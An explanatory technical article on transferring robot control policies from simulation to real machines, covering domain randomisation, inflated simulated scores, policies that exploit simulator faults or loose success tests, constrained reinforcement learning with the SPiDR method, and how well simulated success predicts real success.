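The live data can be wrong too. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Decision-Making in Autonomous Robots*, Voß and Jedelhauser describe a synchronised twin for a mobile robot intended for particle accelerator tunnels at DESY, a German research centre. They call for continuous filtering and plausibility checks, because lost network packets, failed sensors and slow computation can all make the twin disagree with a robot that is working normally. Without these checks, an automatic calibration program might adjust an accurate twin to match a broken sensor.

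Their design also retrains the policy automatically. If the torque exceeds a threshold, which suggests a collision, the real robot stops. The software then copies the situation into the twin, makes many variants of it, trains the policy on them, checks the new policy in simulation and sends it back to the robot. Voß and Jedelhauser had not yet evaluated this on a real robot. Because the same twin is used to train and check the new policy, if the collision happened because the twin had the wrong friction or was missing a cable, the policy could pass the check and fail again in the tunnel. A slow, supervised test on the real robot would reduce this risk.

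In the container hall, engineers should recalibrate when a measured value falls outside the training range or when the replay error clearly rises. They should retest the policy after any change to the gripper, load, layout, cameras or controller software, and after any collision or protective stop they can't explain. Recalibration doesn't replace the retest, because entering a friction coefficient of 0.25 makes the twin accurate again but doesn't show whether the old policy still works on the slippery shelf.

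### Domain randomisation

Even a freshly calibrated twin is slightly wrong, so developers also use domain randomisation and train the policy across many variants of it. If ξ stands for one complete set of simulator parameters and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the software draws them, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average of J_ξ(π), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J_ξ(π) is the policy's average reward in the version of the simulator with parameters ξ. In imitation learning, the algorithm minimises the average difference from the demonstrated actions instead. The procedure is:

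1. Choose which parameters to vary, and a range for each.
2. Draw a value for each parameter and set up a simulated scene with those values. In practice, thousands of scenes with different values run at once.
3. Run the policy in these scenes and record its rewards.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new values, and finally test the policy with values that it did not meet in training.

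Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, explain that randomised scenes should vary enough that the real scene falls within their range, but need not match reality exactly.

Suppose developers train the container arm with shelf friction values drawn from between 0.2 and 0.5. A container released at 0.5 m/s then slides between 25 mm and 64 mm. If it has to stop within a zone 10 mm long, no single release point works for every friction value at that speed. The policy can instead release the container at 0.25 m/s, closer to its final place. The slides then range from 6 mm to 16 mm, which just fits within the zone. The policy works on every shelf in the range, but it is slower than it needs to be on the real shelf, where friction is 0.30.

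With a friction range of 0.28 to 0.32, the policy could keep the higher speed, because the stopping points would differ by less than 6 mm. But if spilled oil then lowered friction to 0.2, the container would slide about 20 mm too far and might fall off the shelf. Even a wide range does not guarantee safety, because the training objective is an average and the policy can still fail badly in rare cases.

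Jin and colleagues measured the benefits of randomisation in an unusually large study of more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. They trained a VLA on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, with no real data. When trained without randomisation, it rang a bell in 2.7% of real attempts. Varying the background, lighting, distracting objects, camera position and table height in training raised this to 49.7%. Average success across all five tasks rose from 7% to 38%.

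Average success depended heavily on which parameter was varied. Varying only the height of the table raised it to 27%, and varying only the camera position raised it to 21%. Background alone gave 15%, lighting 13% and distracting objects 8%. Height and camera position change where things appear relative to the arm, so the policy has to learn to use what the camera shows instead of repeating a memorised movement. The robots still failed far too often for a factory, and the study counted only successes, without reporting how often the arms hit something or how hard they pressed.

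### How wide the range should be

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises developers to identify the important parameters as accurately as is practical, then randomise what they remain unsure of. If the randomised range is too wide, the policy may behave cautiously even on a robot that matches the standard settings. The combination of values also matters, because a scene that pairs an empty container with the weight of a full one could teach the policy to rely less on visual input.

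Several recent experiments found that a medium range of variation in the training data worked best. In *AffordSim* (2026), policies trained in simulation had to put a real banana on a plate, with the banana's position varying within a 10 cm window. A VLA called Pi 0.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts when its training data had no variation in position, three when the training window was also 10 cm, five at 20 cm and four at 30 cm. The last two results differ by a single attempt, which does not prove that 30 cm was too wide. But the 30 cm window needed 2,700 demonstrations, compared with 1,200 for the 20 cm window, and brought no measurable benefit.

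Walking robots show a similar pattern. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a full-sized humanoid in simulation. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.201 m/s with medium ones and 0.265 m/s with wide ones. The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained policies for standard test problems under one set of conditions and tested them under another. Wide ranges that covered the new conditions did not consistently beat narrow ones. On a task called finger-spin, the narrow range did well even though the test conditions lay outside it.

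Varying a simulation's parameters over a wide range cannot make up for an effect that the simulation lacks. The humanoid study trained one policy by varying the usual parameters, including motor strength and delay. The real robot walked about as well with this policy as with the alternatives on an ordinary laboratory floor, but on a gym mat 6 cm thick it fell with every trained version of the policy. No combination of the chosen parameters had produced ground that gives way underfoot. The researchers also trained a policy while a neural network added disturbing torques to the joints that depended on the robot's motion. With that policy, the robot crossed the mat every time. Testing only on the laboratory floor would not have revealed the difference, and a falling humanoid can injure anyone next to it.

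Developers can also use measurements to set the range of randomisation. *PIN-WM* (2025) criticises drawing every parameter evenly from a broad range, because this covers far more than the real world and often produces overcautious policies. Its method learns a physical model from real data and randomises around that model. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) reports a 75% success rate for this method when a real robot pushed objects, against 30% for another simulator, RoboGSim. The comparison changes both the simulator and the randomisation, so it does not show how much the narrower randomisation contributed.

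Researchers disagree about how much randomisation developers still need. Aljalbout and colleagues say it reduces the need for painstaking calibration. Morgenstein and colleagues say that teams building legged robots have largely moved from it towards more rigorous measurement. Apptronik can measure its own robot as often as it likes, but a warehouse operator who handles thousands of different packages cannot measure them all and will probably have to rely more on randomisation.

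### Policies that work out the physics as they go

If the shelf's friction were known, a policy would not have to trade speed for caution. Some policies estimate friction from what has just happened. For example, the container arm could gently push a container at 0.2 m/s. A slide of 10 mm would mean the friction coefficient is about 0.2, and a slide of 4 mm would mean it is about 0.5. To make the container slide 42.5 mm next, the arm would release it at 0.41 m/s on the slippery shelf and 0.65 m/s on the rough one.

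Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a version of this idea, trains in two stages. In the first, the policy receives a compressed summary of the true friction, weights and motor strengths in the simulator. In the second, another network learns to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot uses only this estimate because the true values are not available to it. Aljalbout and colleagues describe RMA as a famous example but give no success rates for it.

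The method works only when the robot's movements reveal the missing information. Carrying a container through the air gives the policy no information about the shelf. The first push on a new surface also happens before the policy has any estimate, and a wet patch halfway along would make a good estimate wrong. Developers can reduce the risk by making the first contact slow. Memory also seems to help little with effects that never appeared in training. The controller in the humanoid study includes a network that summarises recent sensor readings. If every version used this network, as the description implies, it did not stop the policy trained with ordinary randomisation from falling on the mat.

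### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers who have some real demonstrations can train on both kinds of data at once. A simple version minimises

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are the policy's average errors on real and simulated demonstrations, and α sets how much weight the real ones receive. The weight matters because simulated data is so easy to produce. With 100 real demonstrations and 10,000 simulated ones, drawing examples at random would make only about 1% of the training real. Some methods choose the weight case by case and give less to simulated experience that disagrees strongly with real recordings.

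*Physical AI* cites an average improvement of 38% in real-world performance from this kind of mixed training. The real data can correct errors that nobody has identified or modelled, such as an odd reflection on the trolley. But like other recordings of normal work, demonstrations in which people carefully deliver containers include almost no near misses, so the policy still depends on the simulation for those.

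### Whether more fidelity is always better

Developers try to make simulators more realistic on the assumption that this will produce better policies. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, tested this assumption with four-legged robots that had to find their way through unfamiliar buildings. In their detailed simulation, a physics engine calculated the movement of the legs 240 times a second. In the simple one, the software moved the whole robot directly to its next position once a second and left it where it was if the move would cause a collision.

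The researchers then ran the policies on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot in an office lobby. Policies from the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 runs. Those from the detailed simulation reached it in 40% or about 67% of runs, depending on the simulator, and came too close to obstacles much more often. Spot's own collision avoidance kept it from hitting anything, but the researchers counted every approach within 0.20 metres as a collision. A policy from the simple simulation averaged 3.1 such approaches per run, and its counterpart from the detailed simulation averaged 41.2. If a run counted as safe only when the robot stayed at least 0.20 metres from obstacles, even the policy that always reached the goal would succeed safely in far fewer runs.

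Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The simple simulation ran so much faster that its policies gained about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies from the detailed simulation also adapted to quirks of the simulated legs that the real robot did not share. Boston Dynamics does not publish Spot's walking software, so the detailed simulation used a different leg controller. The experiment therefore compared leaving the legs out with simulating them inaccurately, and it can't show how well an accurate simulation of Spot would have worked.

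Some added realism did help. Truong and colleagues measured how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed in 6,000 samples, and added matching errors to the simple simulation. The policy's paths became more efficient, and the average number of close approaches fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.8. The researchers restrict their conclusion to tasks in which the policy gives high-level commands, such as a walking speed, and a reliable controller carries them out. They say accurate physics is essential for dexterous handling and for walking itself.

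Later work on handling objects supports that restriction. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic images raised success on the real robot, but only marginally beyond a medium level of quality. Realistic physics also helped, but less. The fall in wiping success from 85% to 51% suggests that physics matters more when the robot has to rub or press on something.

Morgenstein and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first teach their Apollo humanoid to walk in a simplified simulation without joint friction, delay or torque limits, where learning is easier. A second policy then learns to reproduce those movements in a carefully calibrated simulation. They report that this second policy transfers to the real robot without further training, but they give no success rates and don't compare it with a policy trained in the calibrated simulation from the start.

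For safety, it matters where a simulator is accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which a model that was accurate mainly around high-reward behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. This makes sense for finishing a task, but collisions and falls usually earn little reward. A simulator tuned this way could be least accurate when developers need to predict how hard the arm will hit someone.

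A recent navigation study shows that problems other than simplified physics can cause failures. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, had Spot search a university building for objects such as fridges and backpacks. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in simulation, although the buildings, target objects and parts of the software also differed. In five trials, the robot entered an off-limits area. In two others, an operator stopped it as it tried to walk through a glass wall that its software had not detected, an error that a better simulation of its legs would not have prevented.

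## Why a policy can be safe in simulation and unsafe on the machine

A simulator's errors can make a task look harder or easier than it is. The simulated peg that jammed in its hole, for instance, would have fallen into the real one. Even over many policies and runs, these errors usually don't cancel out to give an accurate average accident rate. Developers choose the policies that score best, define success in ways that can miss bad outcomes, and average results over many simulated scenes. Each of these habits tends to make a policy look safer than it is.

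### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Suppose developers train 20 policies for the container arm, and each would deliver 80% of containers in the real hall. The simulated success rate is off by a different amount for each policy, because one relies more on friction and another more on the camera. These errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developers install the policy with the highest simulated score. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, or 9 points, so the chosen policy appears to succeed about 89% of the time in simulation but delivers 80% of containers in the hall.

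The general rule is

E[ max Ĵ_i ] ≥ max J_i

where J_i is the true success rate of policy i, Ĵ_i is its simulated success rate, and E means the average over all the errors the simulator might make. To see why, take the policy that is truly best. The highest simulated score is always at least as high as that policy's simulated score, which on average equals its true success rate. The highest score must therefore average at least that much, even though no single policy's score is biased.

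The bias grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 policies instead of 20, the winner would appear to reach about 96%. Running each policy more often in the simulator would not help, because extra runs average out luck but not the simulator's errors. Similarly, if developers pick the policy with the lowest simulated collision rate, that rate will understate the real one.

Training is selection on a much larger scale. At every update, the algorithm keeps the changes that raised the reward, whether through better behaviour or through a fault in the simulated physics. Researchers describe this as the policy "exploiting" the simulator, without implying intent. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, cites roboticist Rodney Brooks's early discussion of robots that overfit to effects found only in simulation.

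The mathematical version appears in work by Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy trained on n randomly drawn variants of a simulator and define the simulation optimisation bias as

bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, Ĵ_n(θ) is its average reward in the n variants, and J(θ) is its average reward over all the variants that could have come up. They prove that this bias is never negative, and show that the best training score, on average, never rises as n grows. An optimiser can tailor a policy to the peculiarities of three variants, but with three thousand it has to find a policy that works in most of them.

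Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training, based on an estimate of how far the policy has overfitted to the simulated variants it trained on. They used the rule to train controllers for two laboratory balancing devices, a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, entirely in randomised simulation. Both controllers ran on the real equipment without further training.

The proof assumes that the real system is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated variants. Training on more variants therefore reduces overfitting to particular variants, but it does not correct errors that all of them share, such as leaving a hanging cable out of every simulated hall.

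### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine indoor navigation policies trained in Habitat, a widely used simulator of building interiors. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, scanned the room to make a simulated copy, and ran each policy 45 times in the copy and 45 times on a small wheeled robot in the real room.

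With the simulator set up much as it had been for a public competition that year, eight of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success across all nine was only 0.18, so success in simulation was a very poor predictor of success on the real robot.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the surface, and the policy learned to use this to get round corners quickly. The scoring exaggerated the benefit because the software measured each move as a straight line from start to finish. A slide around a corner therefore counted as a shortcut through the wall, and some paths were scored as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.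 A policy trained this way has learned that there is no penalty for touching things, which would be dangerous in a hospital delivery robot moving among beds and walking frames.

When the researchers switched sliding off in the simulated test, the correlation between simulated and real success rose from 0.18 to 0.844. They chose this setting because it gave the highest correlation of the 22 combinations of sliding and simulated motion error they tried. They used the same nine policies and the same room to choose the setting and to report the result, so the 0.844 is probably too high as well.

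Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best in the real room. It scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with path length, while the two trained without sliding scored 0.33 and 0.44. Those two had also trained with simulated motion errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. Sliding left the simulated test unable to separate good policies from bad ones, but these scores suggest that it did not make every policy trained with it worse.

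Sliding was still on by default in Habitat when Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf re-examined it in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). They report that researchers agree it should be off, and most of the published code they checked switches it off. They trained simulated robots to find the spot from which a given photograph was taken. One published design, which had seemed to do almost as well as much larger systems, succeeded in 83.6% of runs when trained and tested with sliding, but in only 31.7% without it. A larger design, with a vision network already trained to work out the relative position of two cameras, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. All these tests were run in simulation, so even the lower figures do not predict how often a real robot would succeed.

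### Grasps that no real gripper could hold

Robot arms can exploit simulated friction in a similar way. In the *Emergent Dexterity* experiments, the simulated gripper's pads had a friction coefficient of 100. At that value, a quarter of a newton per finger would hold the 5-kilogram container, which needs about 82 newtons per finger when it is dusty. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which builds on those experiments, reports that parts stayed fixed between the pads even in physically implausible grips, and that this was a significant source of failure on the real robot.

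The researchers tried to correct this by lowering the friction coefficient, but of the values they tested (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), training was stable only at 2. They therefore used 2, which is still high for many materials, so some of the error remained in the simulator. They also kept the physics engine's rule of applying the higher coefficient of two touching surfaces, which makes a slippery part held by rough pads as easy to grip as a rough one.

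The policies then ran on a real arm with no further training, using camera images to find and assemble parts on a standard test board.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real success at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a nut onto a bolt | 89% | 37.5% (18 of 48) | 12.5% |
| Inserting a rod into a hole | 93% | 61% (30 of 49) | 29% |
| Fitting a gear between two others | 96% | 94% (47 of 50) | 76% |

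The simulated results differ by only 7 points and don't show that one task will transfer almost perfectly while another will fail more often than it succeeds. The low first-attempt success rates also matter for safety, because each retry is another chance for a part to jam or slip.

The researchers write that, across tasks, policies that grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than policies that exploited simulated contact. This fits the theory, but it is an observation from their work with the robot, and they did not publish separate success rates for the two kinds of policy. They had also made the real board easier to handle by taping over its polished acrylic surface, which a factory may not be able to do with its fixtures. The bare surface reflected the robot into its own camera and was too slippery for policies that turn a part by pushing it against the board.

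*A Balanced Data Diet* also describes a useful precaution against selecting a policy on inflated scores. The camera-based policy learned by imitating another policy, with an update after every step. Its success rate in the training scenes looked too good because each update had just corrected it for its current situation. The researchers therefore kept 6.67% of the scenes out of training and measured success there, which showed that the policy needed to train for longer. Held-out scenes can reveal overfitting to the training scenes, but not a wrong friction coefficient, because they use the same coefficient.

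### Success tests that accept bad work

A simulated result can mislead even when the physics is right, if the software counts the wrong thing as success. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, an assembly counts as complete when the part has the right orientation, sideways position and depth. That is a sensible test of placement, but it does not show that the part will stay in place, because nothing pulls on the part during the test.

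Suppose the container arm is also used to plug in a power connector. The connector's catch engages only in the last 0.5 mm of travel, but the simulated test accepts any depth within 1 mm of full insertion, so a plug that stops 0.7 mm short passes without latching. Nothing in the simulation pulls on the cable, so the plug stays in place. In the plant, vibration could work it loose and expose a live contact. The same kind of error in a machining cell could let a workpiece fly out of its fixture when the cutter touches it.

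Training can make such a loophole worse. Many reward formulas, including the one in *A Balanced Data Diet*, subtract a small penalty for large or fast movements. If the last half-millimetre takes a firm push, a policy that stops short earns slightly more reward than one that finishes the task. Stopping short could then grow from a fault in a few early attempts into the policy's normal behaviour, while the simulated success rate rises.

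Developers can close this loophole by testing whether the assembly does its job. After each simulated insertion, the software could pull on the plug with the force it has to withstand in service, and count the insertion as a success only if the plug holds. Because simulated contact forces are unreliable, engineers would still need to repeat the pull on a sample of real plugs.

Success tests can also be too strict. In the nut-and-bolt task, the reward at first accepted the nut only one way up, although both faces were equally good. On the robot, the policy repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt and flipped it over. The researchers suspected the reward was the cause. After they changed it to accept either face and adjusted how far the arm moved per command, the policy completed the task. This kind of error lowers the simulated score, so developers are more likely to notice it than an error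 that raises the score.

Many success tests don't measure harm. Kadian and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot declared that it had arrived and was within 0.2 metres of the goal. They limited each run to 40 collisions to protect the robot from damage, so a robot could hit obstacles 30 times and still succeed. That was reasonable in a study of navigation among cardboard boxes, but readers need to know what a test permitted before they treat its success rate as evidence of safety.

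### Averages that hide one dangerous floor

Developers can make safety an explicit part of training, usually by deducting points from the reward for each collision. But a policy can then make up for collisions by completing more work. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 10, speeding up increases the total reward as long as it produces more than ten extra deliveries for each extra collision.

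Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The aim is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's average reward, C(π) is its average cost, such as the number of collisions per run, and d is a fixed budget. One common algorithm puts a price on cost and adjusts it during training. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, so extra deliveries can't buy extra collisions beyond the limit.

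The trouble starts when developers combine this with domain randomisation. They usually apply the budget to the average cost over all the simulated variants. Suppose the container arm rides on a mobile base, and developers train it on floors with different amounts of grip. In nine tenths of the settings it hits something in 1% of runs. On the most slippery tenth, where it can't brake in time, it does so in 30% of runs. The average is

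0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

which is inside a budget of 5%. But the real hall has one floor. If it belongs to the slippery tenth, the robot will collide in 30% of runs there, day after day, and the good results on floors that exist only in the simulator will not make up for it.

With a rate of 1% on the other floors, the rate on the slippery tenth could rise further, to 41%, before the average exceeded the 5% budget. If driving faster earns more reward, nothing in the algorithm discourages using that whole allowance.

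Developers could apply the budget to the worst variant instead, and the arm would fail at once. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that such robust methods come with proofs of safety, but says they are hard to scale up and typically require large changes to existing training software. The variant that is worst for safety may also differ from the one that is worst for the task, which complicates the mathematics. An easier first step would be to report the collision rate separately for each range of floor grip, which would be enough to expose the problem in this example.

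### Penalising what the simulations disagree about

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps the average but adds a safety margin that depends on what the robot is doing. It starts from an upper limit on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ average of C_ξ(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average of D(ξ, real)

The first term on the right is the simulated cost, averaged over variants ξ. In the second term, D is the Wasserstein distance between the next state a variant predicts and the real next state, roughly how far the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. D is averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change as the state changes. The discount factor γ, just below 1, sets how much later events count.

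The second term can be large even when the simulator is good. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, which accounts for the effect of a small error at each step on all later steps. Suppose a shift of 1 mm changes the expected number of future collisions by at most 0.001, and the simulator is wrong by 0.5 mm per step on average. The second term is then 99 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.05 collisions, which is roughly the whole 5% budget even if the policy never collides with anything in simulation.

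Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. SPiDR substitutes a quantity that the simulator can supply. At each step of training, the software takes the current state and action, runs them through several variants with different physics, and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It then charges the policy a penalised cost,

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

where c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predictions added up over all parts of the state, and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. The rest of the training is unchanged.

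For example, if the container on the shelf is released at half the speed, it slides a quarter as far on every surface, so the variance in distance falls to a sixteenth. If the whole slide counted as one step, the penalty would push the policy strongly towards the slower release, even without an explicit rule favouring slow releases.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines. A fast remote-controlled car had to drive to a goal position, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow walking commands, with ten trials per policy. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both.

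Caution did not reduce performance much in these tests. The SPiDR car was better at reaching its goal, because the ordinary policy drove faster and often overshot. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of performance when moved from simulation to reality. The SPiDR policies completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, a rival method, followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but it had trained in a single, unrandomised version of the simulator, so the comparison was not fair to it.

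The safety cost on the Go1 rose by 1 whenever any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs may strike each other and make the robot fall. Joint angles are easy to measure accurately, so this is a good test of whether a limit still holds after transfer. It did not measure danger to people, so it does not establish how often a robot trained this way would walk into someone.

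Two simpler remedies worked less well. Training the car in simulation with a much stricter budget, even a budget of zero, lowered the real cost but not to the limit. The researchers also widened the range of throttle variation in simulation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still broke the limit in the test simulator, which included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that the training simulator lacked. No throttle setting could reproduce the effect of a skidding tyre, just as no combination of motor strength and delay had prepared the humanoid for a soft mat.

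### What the guarantee assumes

In SPiDR, As and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the penalised limit in simulation also meets the real limit, provided the penalty is at least as large as the real mismatch requires. They show that disagreement among the variants covers that mismatch with high probability, apart from some remainders. Using more variants shrinks most of these remainders, but not the one that depends on how far reality lies from all the variants taken together. The proof assumes that this distance is small.

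That assumption fails when an effect is missing from every variant. The proof measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something can happen in reality that no variant can produce. In the container hall, the real arm might snag on a cable that appears in none of the simulated scenes. Every variant would predict the same smooth swing through that space. Because their predictions would differ little, the penalty would be small where the simulation was most wrong.

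As and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the variance underestimates any mismatch if the variants' predictions collapse to a single point. They exclude this case by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread, and call the assumption mild because real systems are noisy. But random sensor noise in the simulator would produce that spread without adding any information about the cable.

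Even a small error can make a policy unsafe if every simulated variant shares it, as one of their examples of ordinary randomisation failing shows. A robot chooses between two actions, each of which leads either to a state that brings both reward and cost or to one that brings neither. In every simulated variant, the first action leads to the costly state 55% of the time and the second 50%. In reality, both figures are 5 points higher. If the limit is 55%, training picks the first action, because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. On the real robot, that action leads to the costly state 60% of the time, which exceeds the limit, while the second action would have met it at 55%.

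The proof also assumes that expected future cost changes gradually with the state, but contact is often abrupt. If an arm passes 1 mm from a worker's shoulder, shifting its path 2 mm closer causes a collision. Even the cost in the Go1 experiment jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular joint angle, so strictly it does not meet the condition. The proof is a good reason to penalise disagreement, but it does not certify a particular robot as safe.

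The tests also have a weakness in how λ was chosen. The researchers started with a high value and lowered it on the real machines until the measured cost came close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is high enough, and that later runs only improve performance. This order is sensible, but deciding what is high enough takes prior knowledge. Choosing the least cautious setting that still looks safe in five or ten trials also reintroduces selection bias, this time with real data, because that setting may have passed by luck. New trials with λ fixed would remove this bias.

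Engineers can make the penalty more useful by adding suspected effects to only some of the variants. If half the simulated halls have cables hanging from the ceiling, the outcome of swinging an arm through that space will differ between variants, and the policy will learn to avoid the space or slow down. This works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, so engineers should ask people who know the building, such as the maintenance crew, as well as the people who wrote the simulation.

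## What simulated tests predict about real performance and real safety

Engineers can check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on the real robot in its workplace, then comparing the scores. If the scores agree, engineers have some reason to believe the simulated score of the next policy, which they may not yet want to try near people.

### Running the same test in both places

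Comparing simulated and real runs is fair only if they start the same way. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pack a plush toy into a box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a T-shaped block into a target position. For each task, they generated a fixed set of starting positions and angles in the simulator. In the laboratory, software overlaid the simulated start on the live camera image, and an operator moved the real objects until the two lined up.

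Scoring is harder to match. In the simulator, a program uses the exact position of every object to apply a fixed rule, such as requiring every part of the toy to be inside the box. In the laboratory, a person judges the result and may overlook a foot sticking out by a few millimetres, so the same outcome can count as a success there and a failure in the simulator.

A simulated run and a real run can end differently even when they start from the same conditions. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and a small difference in the first contact can determine whether a grasp holds. Researchers therefore repeat the runs and compare success rates.

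### Correlation, ranking errors and bias

Let x_i be the simulated score of policy i and y_i its real score, with averages x̄ and ȳ over all the policies. Most studies report the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It does not depend on the line's position or steepness. The bias, the average of x_i − y_i, shows whether the simulated scores are too high or too low overall.

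Developers who only want to choose the best policy care about order. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders policies:

MMRV = average over i of ( largest | y_i − y_j | among the policies j that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to i )

The MMRV is 0 if simulation ranks the policies in the right order. Swapping two policies adds more to it the more their real performance differs.

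Suppose engineers test four policies for the container arm in the real hall and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real hall | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 85% | 69% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 61% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 78% |
| Correlation with real hall | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bias | | +22.5 points | 0 |

Simulator A has a perfect correlation and ranks the policies correctly, but its scores are far too high. If the factory needs a success rate of at least 75%, all four policies would pass in A, although only policy 4 is good enough. Simulator B ranks policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order, but only policy 4 would pass in it.

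The same problem is more serious with accident rates. If three policies hit something in 3%, 6% and 9% of simulated runs, and in 9%, 18% and 27% of runs in a real hall, the correlation is perfect even though the real rates are three times as high.

Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. If they add a fifth policy that always fails in both simulation and reality, simulator B's correlation rises from 0.81 to 0.98, although the simulator has not improved. Including early, half-trained versions of a policy can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues included versions from several stages of training, and this wide range partly explains their strong correlation. Their comparison with a simulation built in Isaac Lab is more informative because it uses the same tasks and policies for both simulators. Their simulator, which has more realistic images and physics, had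 a substantially higher correlation on the rope and block tasks.

### How well simulated success predicts real success

Several recent studies report high correlations between simulated and real success rates. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested policies in them without further training. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96, so a straight line fitted to the simulated rates accounts for about 92% of the variation in the real ones. The simulated rates could still be more than a few points above or below the real ones.

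*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) also reports the bias. Hickok built a digital twin of a tabletop setup with the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm that costs about $120 to $150 in parts. He ran five policies in the twin and on the real arm, in surroundings that were not used in their training. Four were VLAs trained only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote control code and used a learned policy for grasping. The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, so the MMRV was 0. But the simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

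The bias ranged from 9 to 31 points across the five policies, so engineers can't reliably correct a new policy's score by subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting 20 points could still leave an error of up to 11 points in either direction, even if the new policy's bias fell within that range.

The perfect ranking is also less certain than it looks. On the real arm, the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 runs, while the VLA it used for grasping succeeded in 24 of 45 on its own. The gap is 11 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 10, so another 45 runs of each could easily reverse the order. Hickok's 95% confidence interval for the MMRV is therefore wide, from 0 to 0.169.

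How well simulation predicts real performance can depend as much on the type of task as on the simulator. The robotics company X Square Robot tested one policy, trained only on real data, on eight tasks in simulation and in reality (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, but fell to 0.74 when the company included three tasks that need precise control. The report's headline figure of 0.84 covers all eight tasks but uses progress scores, which give partial credit for unfinished work. All these correlations compare tasks for a single policy, so they suggest which tasks the policy will do well but do not test whether a policy that does better than another in simulation will also do better in reality.

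In one of the precision tasks, the robot had to place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. It succeeded in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. When it placed the glasses badly in simulation, their legs could fold, and the policy could not handle folded glasses. A company that relied on this simulated test would have rejected a policy that usually worked.

A policy can also behave very differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, but the simulated robot needed repeated attempts in nearly every run, including ten in the example the company describes.

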